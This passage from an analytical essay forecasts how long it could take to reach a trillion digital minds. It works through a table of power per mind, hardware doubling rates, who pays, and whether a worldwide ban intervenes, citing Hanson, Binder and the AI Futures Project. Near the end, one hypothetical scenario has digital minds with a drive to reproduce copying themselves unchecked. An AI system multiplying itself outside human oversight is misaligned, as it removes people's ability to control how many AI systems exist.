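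Hanson expects emulations to pay for themselves, because investors would usually create them for jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. He extrapolates from past economic eras to one that lasts only a year or two, with groups of about a trillion members and an economy that doubles in less than a month. If the stock of chips in late 2026 doubled every month, it would be enough to run a trillion brain-level minds after about 14 months. But existing manufacturing methods are far too slow for that, as explained earlier.

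### Which combinations reach a trillion

The table starts from the roughly 55 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026 and assumes that all of them run minds. Power per mind is for today's hardware and includes cooling and other equipment. The percentages compare the yearly cost of a trillion minds with today's world output, assuming that the cost of computing halves every two years.

| Power per mind | Hardware doubles every | Who pays | Does anyone stop it? | Time to a trillion |
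|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 watts (short conversations) | 7 months | Buyers of work, 9% of output | No | 3–4 years |
| 4 watts | 14 months | Buyers of work, 3% of output | No | 7 years |
| 150 watts (long tasks) | 7 months | Buyers in a much larger economy, 120% | No | 7 years |
| 150 watts | 14 months | Buyers of work, 13% | No | 13 years |
| 1,400 watts (brain-level computing) | 7 months | Buyers in a much larger economy, 500% | No | 8 years |
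| 1,400 watts | 14 months | Buyers of work, 30% | No | 17 years |
| 18 megawatts (detailed emulation) | 14 months | Emulations, from their wages | No | 32 years, with far more efficient memory |
| 4 watts | 15 years | Buyers of work | No | about 90 years |
| 150 watts or more | 15 years | Buyers of work | No | more than 150 years |
| Any | Any | Only people who want company | No | never |
| Any | Any | Anyone | Yes, worldwide and for good | never |

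AI hardware has recently been doubling about every seven months. Binder estimates that a fully automated industry would double every 14 months. The world economy has recently taken roughly 15 years to double.

The scenario in the first row is unlikely despite its modest cost. Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year, these minds would need about a third of the world's present electricity by mid-2030. The scenario in the second row would need about a tenth of the world's present electricity, and several more years to build the power plants. It is the most plausible way to reach a trillion minds within a decade, but it depends on accepting a fairly simple text-based system as a mind and on finding useful work for a trillion of them.

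Only a strict limit on copying could change this result. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow the United States 5 billion H100 equivalents in 2032, which could run about 1.5 trillion of the 4-watt minds. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but that the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage.

In one scenario from the survey responses, people create a million digital minds within five years without thinking much about it. If they then realize what they have done and decide to stop, the population doesn't pass a billion for hundreds of years. If the minds have a drive to reproduce and nobody stops them, the population passes a billion within about two more years.

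The time needed to reach a trillion minds depends most on how long hardware can keep doubling every year or so. A tenfold error in the power each mind needs changes the number of doublings by only 3.3. This shifts the date by two years if hardware doubles every 7 months and four years if it doubles every 14, but by 50 years if it doubles every 15 years. A permanent ban or a lack of customers would have the largest effect, because the doubling would stop.
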